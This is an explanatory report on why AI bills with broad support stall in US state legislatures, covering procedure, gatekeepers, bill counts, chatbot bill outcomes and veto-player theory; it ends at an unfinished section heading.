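# Why AI bills with broad support stall in state legislatures

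## How a state bill becomes law and where it can stop

Each of the fifty US states has its own legislature, which can pass laws on almost any subject that federal law does not already control, including artificial intelligence (AI). Lawmakers in every state introduced AI bills in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracking page from MultiState, a firm that follows state bills for business clients. Most of those bills failed, as most state bills do. Every state legislature except Nebraska's has two chambers, usually a house and a senate, and both must pass a bill before it can become law. Some of the failures are harder to explain, because one chamber passed the bill with few or no votes against and the other ended its session without voting on it. A bill has *stalled* when it passes one chamber and the session ends with no final vote in the other.

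### The main kinds of AI bill

*The State of State AI* (2025), a review of the 2025 sessions by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, named the most capable models, chatbots and health care as the topics likely to stay central in 2026. Bills on automated decisions about people are older and broader than bills on these topics.

*Frontier AI bills* place safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. The versions California and New York legislators took up in 2025 called for written safety protocols. These bills are meant to prevent what their drafters call "catastrophic risks", such as a large security failure that injures people or damages critical infrastructure. They commonly apply only to very large technology companies, according to LexBlog (2026), a legal blogging network.

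*Chatbot bills* cover programs that hold conversations with people, especially "companion" bots that users treat as friends. They usually require operators to tell users they are not talking to a human and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. One South Carolina proposal, which follows a model text by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), would also require safety testing and allow companies to be held liable for harm to users, as EPIC (2026) told a state senate subcommittee.

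Bills on *AI in therapy* restrict what licensed therapists may use software for and keep software from posing as a therapist. As introduced, South Carolina's *S. 788* (2026) would let therapists use AI to book appointments or keep notes, but not to treat clients or detect their emotions. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10,000.

Bills on *automated decisions* cover systems that decide, or help decide, who gets a job, a loan or medical care. They can require companies to disclose that they use such a system, assess its risks in writing, and give the people affected certain rights. One bill can combine several kinds of AI bill. For example, a Connecticut bill on LexBlog's list covered frontier models, chatbots and hiring.

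### From introduction to the first floor vote

Procedure differs from state to state, and often between the two chambers of one state. Brenda Erickson, the expert on procedure at the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), told Minnesota legislators that the fifty states have 99 chambers, each with the right to write its own rules (*Presentation to the Legislative Process Reform Informational Meeting*, 2018). The outline below holds for most of them.

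A member introduces the bill, and hardly anyone can prevent it. About three-quarters of chambers set a deadline for introductions, and about 20 have limited how many bills one member may file, so the main obstacle is the sponsor's choice of which bills to file. The chamber then refers the bill to a committee of members who handle its subject, hear witnesses and can rewrite the text.

Committee is the first place where many bills end. The members can vote a bill down, which usually leaves a tally, but they can vote only on bills that come before them, and the committee's chair generally controls which ones do. The chair decides which bills get a hearing in most chambers, according to the 2004 tables in NCSL's *Inside the Legislative Process*, a survey of how chambers work. When staff of the North Dakota Legislature compared the states' rules, Delaware's senate secretary also said that each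 chair decides whether to hold a hearing. A chair who dislikes a bill can leave it off the agenda until the session is over, so no vote takes place and no member has to explain anything. Someone who can block a bill by keeping it from a vote is a *gatekeeper*.

If the committee approves the bill, it goes to the full chamber, or "floor", where it needs a place on the calendar. The chamber's leaders, such as the speaker of the house, usually decide which bills get one. Some states require further steps before the floor. According to the Washington State Legislature's *How a Bill Becomes a Law*, an approved bill in that state goes to a Rules Committee, and a bill with a large effect on the budget may first have to go through a second committee that deals with money. A bill that never gets onto the calendar dies quietly, like one that never got a hearing, whereas a bill defeated on a roll call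 leaves a record of how each member voted.

### Crossover and the second chamber

After the floor vote, the bill moves to the other chamber, a step known as *crossover*. About half of all chambers set a deadline for passing their own bills. Bills that miss it are usually dead for the year, though MultiState describes ways around it. In Iowa, for example, the spending and tax committees are exempt from the deadlines, so legislators can revive a dead bill by sending it to one of them.

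In the second chamber, the bill starts over with a new committee, chair, calendar and floor vote. The first chamber's vote sends the bill there but does not bind its members, and a 44–0 vote has the same legal effect as a 23–21 vote.

Those gatekeepers can also let a bill run out of time. Bills tend to reach the second chamber late and compete for hearings with that chamber's own bills. Erickson called the pile-up at the end of a session a political reality of legislatures, whether they meet for 60 days or for more than six months. About 40 percent of chambers set a deadline for finishing work on the other chamber's bills, and a chair in one of those chambers can stop a bill by waiting for the deadline to pass.

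Sponsors can try to save time with a *companion bill*, a bill on the same matter that an ally introduces in the other chamber. Committees in both chambers can then hold hearings during the same weeks. However, one chamber must still pass the other's bill. If each passes only its own, the policy does not become law, even though both chambers voted for it.

Ordinary members have ways to get a bill out of a reluctant committee, but some are much harder to use than others. In South Dakota, one-third of a chamber's members can vote to "smoke out" a bill and send it to the floor, according to *Capital Closeup* (2023), a publication of the Council of State Governments' midwestern office. In South Carolina, a member may recall a bill from an inactive committee only by unanimous consent, according to the Municipal Association of South Carolina, so a single objection keeps the bill there.

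In a few states, legislative gatekeepers cannot kill a bill by ignoring it. All members of a North Dakota chamber get the chance to vote on every bill introduced there, CSG Midwest reports. Colorado's constitution requires a committee to consider each bill on its merits and vote on it, a rule known as the GAVEL ("Give a Vote to Every Legislator") Amendment. King (2026) recounts in *Historical Information on Specific Legislative Rules and Constitutional Provisions* that Colorado legislators first proposed it as a resolution in 1988, and a house committee killed it by postponing it indefinitely. Citizens then put the same language on the ballot, and voters adopted it that November. Bills that leave committee must also go onto the calendar in the order in which they arrive, so leaders cannot kill one by leaving it off, according to the Colorado Senate Republicans' *There Isn’t an Option to “Pull”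 a bill in Colorado*. A Colorado committee can still stop a bill that the other chamber strongly supports, but only by voting to do so.

Nebraska's legislature has only one chamber, so a bill there cannot stall in a second one. Every substantive bill gets a public hearing, and a committee that wants to kill a bill can vote to do so.

### One text, one governor, one deadline

If the second chamber also passes the bill, the two chambers must still agree on the same text. A bill the second chamber has amended goes back to the first, which votes on whether to accept the changes. If it refuses, members of both chambers usually negotiate a single text in a *conference committee* and return it to each floor for a final vote. If the negotiators fail to agree, a bill that both chambers supported in some form dies without a vote on any common version. NCSL counted 67 chambers in 2002 that required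 conference committees to meet in public and 13 legislative bodies that did not.

A bill that passes both chambers goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or do nothing. In most states, the bill becomes law if the governor does nothing. In eleven, the governor can kill a bill by doing nothing, typically after the legislature has adjourned. This is called a *pocket veto*. Either kind of veto is the decision of one identifiable person, made without a vote. Legislators can override an ordinary veto by a recorded vote. By MultiState's count, 37 states require a two-thirds majority, seven require three-fifths and six require a simple majority. Vetoes issued after the legislature adjourns are harder to override. Some states hold a special session to consider them, some wait until the next regular session, and Idaho doesn't allow an override.

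Vetoes account for few of the bills that fail. Of the 191,600 bills that state lawmakers considered over the 2025–2026 sessions, fewer than a tenth had reached a governor by June 2026, and vetoes had killed about 0.4 percent. Nearly all the rest stopped in the legislature.

Finally, unfinished bills die when a legislature adjourns for good, unless the rules allow *carryover*, which means holding them for the next year. Most legislatures work in two-year cycles that begin in odd-numbered years, and 44 states were due to enter the second year of a cycle in 2026. MultiState found that 23 of them let bills carry over from 2025 and 21 did not. This affects counts of stalled bills. A bill that had passed only one chamber by the end of 2025 was dead in the 21 states without carryover, but in the other 23 it might still have been pending, often with its place in committee intact.

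Unfinished bills do not carry over from one legislative cycle to the next. In April 2026, as South Carolina's legislature neared the end of the second year of its cycle, O'Toole (2026) reported in *Statehouse sprint* that any bill without a final vote would have to start over in both chambers the next year, even if one chamber had already passed it.

A stalled bill can sometimes be revived. Legislators can take it up in a special session if it fits the session's purpose, although in 14 states only the governor can call one. Illinois lawmakers may take up any stalled bill when they return to deal with vetoes. Legislators can also move the text into a bill that has to pass. South Carolina's senators did this in 2026 when they wrote a property tax cut for older residents into the state budget so that the house would have to deal with it. Most state constitutions limit this tactic by confining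 each bill to one subject, and at least three-quarters of chambers require amendments to be relevant to the bill they amend.

### Voted down, or never called

A state bill can fail by *defeat*, when members vote against it, or by *non-consideration*, when nobody calls it for a vote. Non-consideration is far more common. MultiState observes that the great majority of state bills are neither enacted nor rejected but "gradually peter out." NCSL's standard example of non-consideration is a bill that passes the house but never emerges from a senate committee.

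Some chambers bar a defeated proposal from coming back. In Ohio's house, a house bill that members defeat or indefinitely postpone cannot return during the same two-year General Assembly. North Carolina's house goes further and blocks the main provisions of such a bill from appearing in certain other measures, unless two-thirds of the members voting agree to lift the bar. Neither rule applies to a bill that never came up, so a sponsor who doubts the bill would pass may prefer no vote to a loss. A gatekeeper's refusal to call the bill can then suit both the sponsor and the gatekeeper.

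When a bill is voted down, the vote shows who opposed it. When a bill dies without a vote, an outsider can't tell from the journal why it failed, because the only entry is a referral to committee. A majority may have opposed the bill, one chair may have opposed it, or members may have liked it well enough but run out of session days.

It is puzzling when an AI bill passes one chamber without opposition and then never gets a vote in the other, because members of both chambers answer to the same state's voters and the same party often controls both. In April 2026, South Carolina's senators examined, amended and passed S. 788 with no vote against it, but the action history in LegiPlex's *South Carolina Senate Bill S0788* (2026) shows it going no further than a house committee. If the first vote on such a bill was a fair measure of support, the bill should at least have come up for a vote in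 the second chamber. Either someone with the power to prevent that vote objected when few others did, or the unanimous vote was a poor guide to how much legislators wanted the bill to become law.

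## How often AI bills pass one chamber and die in the other

S. 788 is one of more than a thousand AI bills that state lawmakers considered in 2026, so it is weak evidence of how often such bills stall. Published counts help, but most include only the number of bills introduced and the number enacted.

### Bills introduced and laws enacted

Lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144 of them, or 12 percent, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. (Another MultiState page puts the number enacted at 145.) In 2024 they introduced about 635 and enacted 99, or about 16 percent. Neither share is unusual, since MultiState puts the average for state bills on all subjects at under 15 percent.

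Only 28 of the 144 laws place specific requirements on private companies that build or use AI. Another 67 restrict deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), and most laws of this kind target the people who make or spread them. Another 22 cover only the government's own use of AI. The remaining 27, such as a Mississippi law about a study task force, impose no duties on anyone.

Other trackers report very different totals, mainly because they define an AI bill differently. MultiState includes bills on self-driving cars and facial recognition, as well as budget items that encourage AI investment. The Future of Privacy Forum counted only bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI, and found 210 in 42 states in 2025, of which 20 passed. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) puts the year's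 total at roughly 100 laws. The totals are much closer when trackers count similar kinds of laws. MultiState counted 28 laws with duties for private companies, compared with the Future of Privacy Forum's 20.

Virginia's 2026 session shows how much the definition of an AI bill matters. LexBlog reported that the legislature adjourned without passing any of the 14 AI bills LexBlog was tracking. But Virginia did enact an AI bill that year, HB 797, which directs a state commission to study whether independent organizations could check AI systems against best-practice standards. LexBlog's updates leave out bills that set up workgroups, which probably explains the difference. They also leave out deepfake bills, which made up almost half of the 2025 laws MultiState counted.

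Companion bills also make the enactment rate look lower than it is. New York lawmakers often introduce the same proposal in both chambers. According to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), the firm counts such a pair as two bills when they are introduced but as one law if the proposal passes. A New York proposal that succeeds therefore enters the figures as one success and one failure.

The figures for 2026 are less complete. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by the startup advocacy group Engine, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. States had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, slightly behind the previous year's pace, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Lawmakers in nearly every state with a 2026 session introduced bills to regulate AI, according to CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies.

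### Most bills fail in the first chamber

Most AI bills never pass their first chamber, so they cannot die in the second. MultiState's *Despite Narrow Focus, AI Bills Stall in State Legislatures* covers three groups of narrowly drawn AI bills at a point in 2025 when a little over half the states had finished for the year. One group was 65 bills, introduced in 26 states, on insurers' use of AI, for example in deciding whether to pay for a treatment. Fifty-four had not left their first chamber, one was already law, and four more had cleared their legislatures. About six had passed only one chamber, and some of those still had time to pass the other.

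Bills on software that sets rents did worse. MultiState found that five of 51 had passed their first chamber, or six including a Colorado bill that Governor Jared Polis vetoed. Of 43 bills on AI in employment, one had become law, and three others had passed a single chamber.

Most state bills fail in the first chamber. *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism*, by the political scientists Brown and Garlick, tracks how far state bills on all subjects got between 2009 and 2018. Totals calculated from its table of 675,494 bills show that about 69 percent ended in the first chamber, 7 percent died in the second, and 21 percent became law. Most of the rest failed while the chambers were trying to agree on a text or after reaching the governor. Of the bills that died in the second chamber, about two-thirds got no further than committee. Fewer than 4 percent reached the stage at which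 the full chamber considers a bill for passage, so second chambers rarely kill bills by voting them down on the floor.

### Concurrence rates across the states

The *concurrence rate* is the share of bills passed by one chamber that the second chamber also passes. Brown and Garlick calculated it for each two-year legislative cycle in 44 states, using the histories of 186,453 bills. They left out special sessions and measures that would not change the law, such as resolutions. They also ignored events after the second chamber's vote, such as a failed conference committee or a veto.

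On average, second chambers passed 73.4 percent of the bills that reached them. House and senate bills fared about equally well. The rate varied much more from state to state (a standard deviation of 13.4 points) than within one state over time (5.4 points), which suggests that it depends more on lasting features of each legislature than on the politics of a particular year.

Brown and Garlick tested two such features. The first was disagreement between the chambers. Older theories of two-chamber legislatures predict that each chamber will block more of the other's bills when their members want different things. The second was *professionalism*, political scientists' term for how much pay, staff and time in session legislators have. They used regression, which estimates how the concurrence rate changes with one factor while the others stay fixed.

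Disagreement between the chambers, measured as the gap between the middle member of each on a left–right scale, mattered surprisingly little. Moving from a small gap (one standard deviation below the average) to a large one (one above it) lowered the predicted rate by only 2 to 3.5 points, and the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero in any model. When different parties controlled the two chambers, the rate was about 5 or 6 points lower, though the evidence for that was borderline.

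Session length had a much larger effect. A comparable move from a short session to a long one was associated with an 11-point drop, approximately, in the concurrence rate, which is the share of one chamber's bills that the other passes. By the model's estimate, a legislature that meets for twice as many days has a rate roughly 7 or 8 percentage points lower. Pay and staff spending had no detectable effect of their own.

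This is the opposite of what one would expect if bills stalled mainly for lack of time, since legislatures with more days would then pass more of the bills that reach their second chambers. Brown and Garlick considered whether a hurried chamber approves only as many of the other chamber's bills as it can examine. On average, they found the reverse, though they allow that a few states may behave this way. The passage rate also did not fall noticeably in legislatures where more bills crossed over.

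Their explanation is that hurried chambers lack the resources to examine each other's bills and so pass most of them with little scrutiny. Utah's legislature passes an average of 462 bills in its 33 working days a year. The typical successful bill gets 6.7 minutes on the floor of its first chamber and 4.7 in the second, including voting. Utah's senate rules call for two floor votes on each bill, but the senate held only one on 58 percent of the house bills that passed, compared with 33 percent of its own. On this account, legislators with more time can examine the other chamber's bills properly and reject more of them.

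It isn't clear that longer sessions produce more scrutiny, however. Brown and Garlick's example of a legislature whose chambers really check each other is Massachusetts, where in 2018 the senate failed to act on a house bill on horse racing, and racing became temporarily illegal. The senate president was holding the bill to punish the house speaker for not acting on one of the senate's priorities. A long session leaves more room for this kind of bargaining as well as for careful reading.

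The study compares whole legislatures, so it can't rule out that particular bills die for lack of time. A bill that reaches a committee three days before the deadline may do so even in a state with a high concurrence rate. California is an exception to the pattern, because it meets nearly all year and also has a high concurrence rate. The data end in 2018, before most of the AI bills discussed here, and leave out South Carolina, Maine and Massachusetts, whose bill numbers do not separate ordinary bills from resolutions. The study therefore has no concurrence rate for S. 788's state.

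Brown and Garlick also controlled for state caps on the number of bills a legislator may introduce, because legislators who can file only a few have less reason to file one they don't intend to pass. The concurrence rate was 8 to 10 points higher in states with caps.

### Unanimous votes on AI bills in 2026

Brown and Garlick's average covers bills that passed their first chamber by any margin. Nobody appears to have published a count of AI bills that passed one chamber unanimously and then stalled. Counts of failed bills often don't record where a bill stopped. For example, *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) sorts 43 bills and laws on labeling AI-generated content, from 2022 to the start of 2025, into seven enacted laws and 36 "rejected" bills. The "rejected" label does not distinguish a bill that lost a vote from one that never had one.

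A small tally for 2026 can follow bills whose first floor vote was reportedly unanimous to their final outcomes. LexBlog reported such votes for one Georgia bill and two Hawaii bills in March, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reported one for an Iowa bill a little earlier. All four regulate chatbots. The outcomes come mainly from the tracker of chatbot bills that Gluck and Fryc (2026) keep for the Future of Privacy Forum. With S. 788, the tally includes five bills.

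| Bill | First chamber | Second chamber | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia SB 540 | Senate, unanimous | House passed it | Became law |
| Iowa SF 2417 | Senate, unanimous | House passed it | Became law |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | Senate, 25–0 | House, 51–0 | Became law |
| Hawaii HB 1782 | House, unanimous | Senate passed an amended version | Died in conference |
| South Carolina S. 788 | Senate, no votes against | No floor vote | Stalled in committee |

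Three of the five became law, and only S. 788 stalled in the strict sense. On this evidence, AI bills that pass their first chamber unanimously do not usually stall.

Five bills are a very small sample, though, and not a random one, because they are on the list only if someone reported their votes, and S. 788 is there because it stalled. Four of the five concern chatbots, on which legislators in both parties passed laws in 2026, so bills on hiring or frontier models could easily have done worse. LexBlog and Troutman Pepper Locke describe the Georgia and Iowa votes as unanimous without giving numbers, so their reports don't show how many members were absent. A proper count would need the roll call for every AI bill that passed a chamber in a given session.

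### How Hawaii's two chatbot bills were really one

Counting failed bills can also make a success look like a failure. Hawaii's HB 1782 and SB 3001 were companion bills on AI companions and the protection of minors. HB 1782 crossed to the Senate on March 10 (BillTrack50, *HI HB1782*, 2026), the same day the Senate passed SB 3001 by 25–0 (PolicyRisk, 2026).

Each chamber then amended the other's bill. The House passed its version of SB 3001 by 51–0 on April 14, with an effective date of July 1, 3000, an obvious placeholder that left the real date for later negotiation. HB 1782 got nearly as far. The last action listed on Civil Beat's bill-tracking page, *HB 1782* (2026), is an April 23 notice that the House had appointed members to a conference committee, so the Senate must already have passed the bill in some form.

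On April 29, negotiators from the two chambers agreed on a final text for SB 3001, with no one voting against it. Both chambers approved that text on May 6, by 25–0 and 51–0, and Governor Josh Green signed it on July 14. PolicyRisk counts 246 votes in favor and none against across all recorded committee and floor votes on the bill. HB 1782 died on May 8, according to Ungovr's *Hawaii* (2026), a guide to AI law in the state.

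HB 1782 stalled after passing one chamber unanimously, but much of it seems to have survived in SB 3001. Gluck and Fryc list HB 1782 as inactive, and Ungovr lists it as dead. The negotiators on SB 3001 reported that they had added legislative findings to that bill (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026). The findings in the final law, the *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2026), repeat long passages of HB 1782 almost word for word, including its list of ways companion chatbots can harm minors.

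Hawaii's law omits several provisions of HB 1782, which would have required companies to check users' ages, publish a plan for protecting minors, and pay up to $15,000 per violation per day. In the law's findings, the legislature warns against making companies collect identity documents to verify age. The law is stricter than HB 1782 in one respect. Chatbots must remind minors at least hourly that they are talking to AI, unless a disclaimer stays on the screen, while HB 1782 called for a reminder every three hours. Legislators chose one version of a policy over another, so it would be a mistake to record HB 1782 as a stalled bill, although someone who cared mainly about age checks could fairly say that those had failed.

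A Senate chatbot bill in Washington, SB 5984, probably also stalled because the legislature enacted a very similar House bill, HB 2225. Gluck and Fryc list SB 5984 as inactive, but it had passed the Senate and a House committee.

### Chatbot bills as a larger test

Gluck and Fryc's tracker also provides a larger group to compare with Brown and Garlick's average. It lists chatbot bills that passed at least one chamber, whatever the margin, which is the right starting point for the comparison. In August 2026, it showed eleven state bills signed that year, one vetoed and eight inactive. Excluding Nebraska's bill, because the state has only one chamber, eight of the remaining 19 were inactive, or 42 percent.

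That is more than the roughly 27 percent that Brown and Garlick's average would predict, but they would have counted HB 1782 as a success because Hawaii's Senate passed it. By that standard, at most seven of the 19 bills failed in the second chamber. If chatbot bills were no more likely to stall than other bills, a group of 19 would still have seven or more failures about one time in five. Leaving out the Hawaii and Washington duplicates lowers the figure to six of 17, or 35 percent.

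Two of those six come from Oklahoma, where the House passed one chatbot bill (HB 3544) and the Senate passed another (SB 1521). Neither became law. Both chambers had voted to regulate chatbots, so opposition in one chamber can't explain why the bills failed.

Stalled bills look about as common among chatbot bills as among state bills generally, as a share of all bills introduced. Gluck and Fryc were following 98 chatbot bills in August, and the eight inactive ones made up about 8 percent. In Brown and Garlick's data, 7 percent of all bills died in the second chamber. The August share is provisional because the number of chatbot bills had grown to about 126 in 37 states by November, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

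The tracker probably makes stalling look somewhat more common than it was. Seven state entries were still undecided in August, including two New York bills that had passed both chambers. The tracker also listed no Tennessee bills, although Engine reports that the state enacted two chatbot laws in 2026. One makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to do things such as provide emotional support, and the other only commissions a study. The tracker also omits vote counts, so it doesn't show whether the stalled bills passed their first chamber by wide or narrow margins.

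## How veto players can stop a bill that most members support

Several people and bodies, which political scientists call *veto players*, must each agree before the law can change. Any one of them can stop a bill by refusing, so one speaker can block a bill that nearly every other legislator would vote for.

### Veto players and the winset

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) defined a veto player as an individual or group that must agree before policy can change. A group, such as a legislative chamber, agrees by majority vote. Tsebelis wanted to compare how easily different countries can change their laws. He looked at who could stop a new law in each country, rather than sorting countries into types such as presidential and parliamentary. In the United States, the Constitution gives the power to stop a new law to the president, the House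 and the Senate. In a country with a coalition government, each party in the coalition usually has it.

State constitutions make the two chambers and the governor veto players, although legislators can sometimes override the governor. Chamber rules often give others, such as a speaker or committee chair, the power to block a bill.

Each veto player compares a bill with the *status quo*, the law that applies if no bill passes. For many AI bills, that means no specific state rule on the subject. The *winset* is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. If the winset is empty, no bill can pass, and if it is small, only bills close to the current law can pass.

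Tsebelis showed that adding a veto player can never make the winset larger. Any policy that four players all prefer to the status quo is also one that the first three prefer, so the fourth can remove options but cannot add any. He also showed that the winset tends to shrink, and never grows, as one player's preferences move farther from the others' along the same line.

A group that decides by majority vote can be persuaded to change a policy more easily when its members disagree among themselves. In Tsebelis's example, three legislators decide by majority vote how much to spend on defense and on social security. Unless their preferred budgets lie on a straight line, two of them can always agree on a change. If all three had to agree, there might be no change they could accept. A speaker decides alone, so a sponsor who can't persuade the speaker can't look for a different majority.

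Counting veto players can be misleading. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) describes an "absorption rule", under which a new veto player makes no difference if their preferences lie among those of the existing ones. A legislature with six like-minded gatekeepers may change the law as easily as a legislature with one.

### A bill that everyone but the speaker prefers

In a simple example, AI policies lie on a line from 0 (no regulation) to 1 (strict regulation). Each person has an *ideal point*, the policy they like best, and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it. The status quo is 0, and the first chamber has passed a bill at 0.6.

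Every member of both chambers except the second chamber's speaker has an ideal point above 0.3, which is halfway between no regulation at 0 and the bill at 0.6, so these members all prefer the bill. If all members vote for the policy they prefer, the bill passes the first chamber unanimously and would pass the second with one vote against.

The speaker's ideal point is 0.2, which is 0.2 from no regulation and 0.4 from the bill, so he prefers no regulation. He can prevent a vote in the second chamber by leaving the bill off the calendar, which he controls.

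The speaker would still accept some AI regulation. A person with ideal point *x* prefers any bill between 0 and 2*x* to the status quo of 0, because such a bill is closer to *x* than 0 is. The speaker would therefore accept any bill between 0 and 0.4. A governor with an ideal point of 0.1 would accept only bills between 0 and 0.2, so adding that governor shrinks the winset to that range.

| Person | Ideal point | Distance from no regulation | Distance from the bill | Bills this person prefers to no regulation |
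|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle member of each chamber | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 to 1 |
| Least enthusiastic ordinary member | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0 to 0.62 |
| Second chamber's speaker | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Governor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 |

Under the absorption rule, the speaker no longer limits what can become law with this governor in office, because the speaker would accept any bill the governor would sign. Holding back the bill at 0.6 only saves the governor from having to veto it.

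The governor's limit of 0.2 holds only if the veto is final, for example because the legislature has already adjourned and cannot override it. If the chambers passed a bill at 0.35 and the governor vetoed it while they were still in session, every legislator, including the speaker, would rather override the veto than have no regulation.

### What this implies about narrowed bills

The *gridlock interval* is the range of existing policies that can't be changed because at least one veto player would block any change. If policies are placed on a line from least to most strict, the interval runs from the lowest ideal point among the veto players to the highest. Each chamber's ideal point is that of its middle member, because the members on either side can't form a majority without that person. If the speaker is at 0.2 and the middle members of both chambers are at 0.5, the gridlock interval is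 0.2 to 0.5. The speaker would block any bill that made a law in that range stricter, and a majority of either chamber would block any bill that weakened it.

The status quo of 0 lies outside this interval, so the model predicts that the state will get a law, but a weaker one than the first chamber passed. If the sponsor cuts the bill from 0.6 to just under 0.4, for example by covering fewer companies or lowering the penalties, every veto player would prefer it to no law. But if the speaker's ideal point were 0, the interval would start at 0, and no amount of narrowing would help.

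How far the sponsor has to narrow the bill depends on who makes the last offer. Tsebelis calls a veto player who can make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal an *agenda setter*. If the sponsor can make that offer, the bill ends up just under 0.4, the most the speaker will accept. If the speaker can rewrite the bill and return it on the last day of the session, it ends up at 0.2, his ideal point. If the governor at 0.1 is also a veto player, both the sponsor and the speaker would choose a bill just under 0.2, so who makes the last offer matters less as the winset shrinks.

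Sponsors and gatekeepers don't always agree on a narrower bill, even if it would leave everyone better off. In the model, this can happen for a few reasons.

A sponsor who expects a friendlier speaker soon may prefer to let a bill stall. Leaving the governor aside, suppose the sponsor passes a bill at 0.39. That law is inside the gridlock interval, so nobody can strengthen it while the current speaker stays in office. If the next speaker has an ideal point of 0.4, he will accept nothing stricter than 0.41, because anything stricter would be further from his ideal point than the existing law. If the first bill had died, he would have let a bill at 0.6 through, because 0.6 is closer to his ideal point than the status quo of 0.

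A speaker may block a narrow bill he supports if the rules don't stop other members from broadening it. If he sends a bill at 0.3 to the floor, a majority there would want to amend it to 0.5, which he likes less than no regulation. *Comparing Leviathans* (Shor and Kistner 2023), a study of votes in all fifty state legislatures, describes the same risk for a majority party that can't limit amendments.

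Passing a bill also takes time and effort. Tsebelis points out that veto players may not bother if the only change they can agree on is slight, which leaves the status quo in place. The governor in the example would gain very little from a law at 0.19, which is almost as far from his ideal point as no law at all.

Real bills also differ in more than strictness. Hawaii's chatbot law was weaker than HB 1782 on age checks but stricter on reminders. When a bill covers two or more issues, legislators can give ground on one to gain on another, but they can also want changes in opposite directions. In that case, there may be no bill that all of them prefer to the status quo, even though each wants to change it.

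Tsebelis's evidence on small changes comes from laws on working hours and working conditions in parliamentary democracies. Countries with many veto players passed significant laws of this kind less often than countries with one or few, especially when the many veto players held policy positions that were far apart. They passed more laws overall, but most were minor. State AI laws look somewhat similar, because most of those enacted in 2025 placed no specific requirements on private companies. But legislators may also have proposed few bills with such requirements, or more of them may have agreed about deepfakes.

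### Evidence from the rules of state legislatures

The theory implies that rules letting someone withhold a vote on a bill should affect which bills pass. State legislatures are a good place to test this because they do similar work under different rules. Congress offers less to compare because it has only two chambers, and both rarely change their rules.

Much of this research is about party leaders and relies on the *majority roll rate*, the share of votes on which a bill passes even though most of the majority party's members voted against it. Leaders who can keep bills off the floor should be able to prevent most of these defeats, so a lower rate is a sign of stronger gatekeeping.

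Sarah Anzia and Molly Jackman compared all 99 state legislative chambers, using a National Conference of State Legislatures survey and their own survey of legislative clerks to learn which chambers let the majority party block bills in committee or keep them off the calendar (Hamm 2019, *An Assessment of State-Legislative Research*). In votes from the 1999–2000 session, majority parties with these powers had significantly lower roll rates, meaning that bills passed less often over the opposition of most of the party's members. Jackman later found that gatekeeping was weaker where the whole chamber votes on committee membership or where a majority can force a bill out of committee.

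Comparisons between states can't fully separate the effect of the rules from other differences between the states. Cox, Kousser and McCubbins (2010), in *Party Power or Preferences?*, looked for cases in which the rules differed but the legislators were much the same. One was Colorado's House before and after voters adopted the GAVEL Amendment, which weakened gatekeepers there. After the change, the House's Republican majority lost more votes to the opposition, and the bills that passed moved policy further to the left.

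The other case was California's Assembly, where fiscal committee rules let majority-party leaders control some bills but not others, through an arrangement called the Suspense File. Most minority-party members were on the losing side much more often on the bills that leaders controlled. The same legislators voted on both groups of bills, so differences between legislators can't explain the result, although differences between the bills might. Hamm treats the two cases together as strong evidence that agenda rules affect what passes.

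According to Wikisum's *Cox, Kousser, and McCubbins*, an unsigned set of student notes, the majority party did far better than the minority even without control of the agenda, so persuasion and party unity must matter more than formal powers. This is a weak source, and the conclusion doesn't quite follow, since a majority party would win most votes just by having more members. But it is a fair reminder that gatekeeping rules had a limited effect on results that already favored the majority.

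Crosson's *Stalemate in the States* (2019) is more relevant to stalled bills because it studied policy change instead of roll rates. Crosson counted a party leader who controlled the calendar as an additional veto player when he calculated each state's gridlock interval. Between 1995 and 2014, states with wider intervals changed policy less. He measured change by the number of bills passed and by how far states complied with the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 federal health care law. Among states whose legislators were about equally divided, he still found less change where leaders could block bills.

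Howard and Provins (2026), in *When Process Becomes Power*, asked at which stage of the legislative process the rules matter most. They recorded 28 rules in state chambers, including whether the majority can deny a bill a hearing and who sets the calendar. They compared these rules with scores of how effectively each legislator moved bills from introduction to law between 1993 and 2017. The scores average 1 in each chamber.

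Each additional rule favoring the majority was associated with a gap about 0.07 wider between the two parties' average scores. The association was strongest in committee, about twice as large as at introduction. This fits the theory, because a committee chair is often the first person who can block a bill.

Howard and Provins expected rules that apply equally to everyone, such as speaking limits and deadlines for committee action, to narrow the gap between the parties. Instead, each additional rule of this type was associated with a gap about 0.06 wider. Deadlines could widen the gap if they let a chair kill a bill by waiting, but Howard and Provins grouped deadlines with other rules, so their results don't show which ones were responsible. They also assumed that each chamber's rules stayed the same for 24 years.

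Shor and Kistner have the largest collection of votes, covering more than a million bills and 687,415 floor votes in all fifty states from 2011 to 2023. The majority party was rolled on 1.2 percent of floor votes, meaning that a measure passed even though most of the party's voting members opposed it. In Congress, the majority party was rolled on under 0.5 percent of final votes on bills between 2013 and 2021.

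Republican majorities were rolled on 1.6 percent of votes and Democratic majorities on 0.4 percent. In New Hampshire's House, the rate was 4.5 percent under Republicans, fell to 0.9 percent when Democrats took over for 2013 and 2014, and rose to 20 percent when Republicans returned. Chamber rules seldom change, so they can't explain swings like these. Divisions within the Republican Party may be part of the explanation, because more divided Republican majorities were rolled more often, while Democratic majorities showed no such pattern.

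These differences make it harder to infer a gatekeeper's strength from the rulebook. Two speakers with identical powers may use them differently, or one may face members who are more willing to work with the other party.

### Why members might let the speaker block a bill

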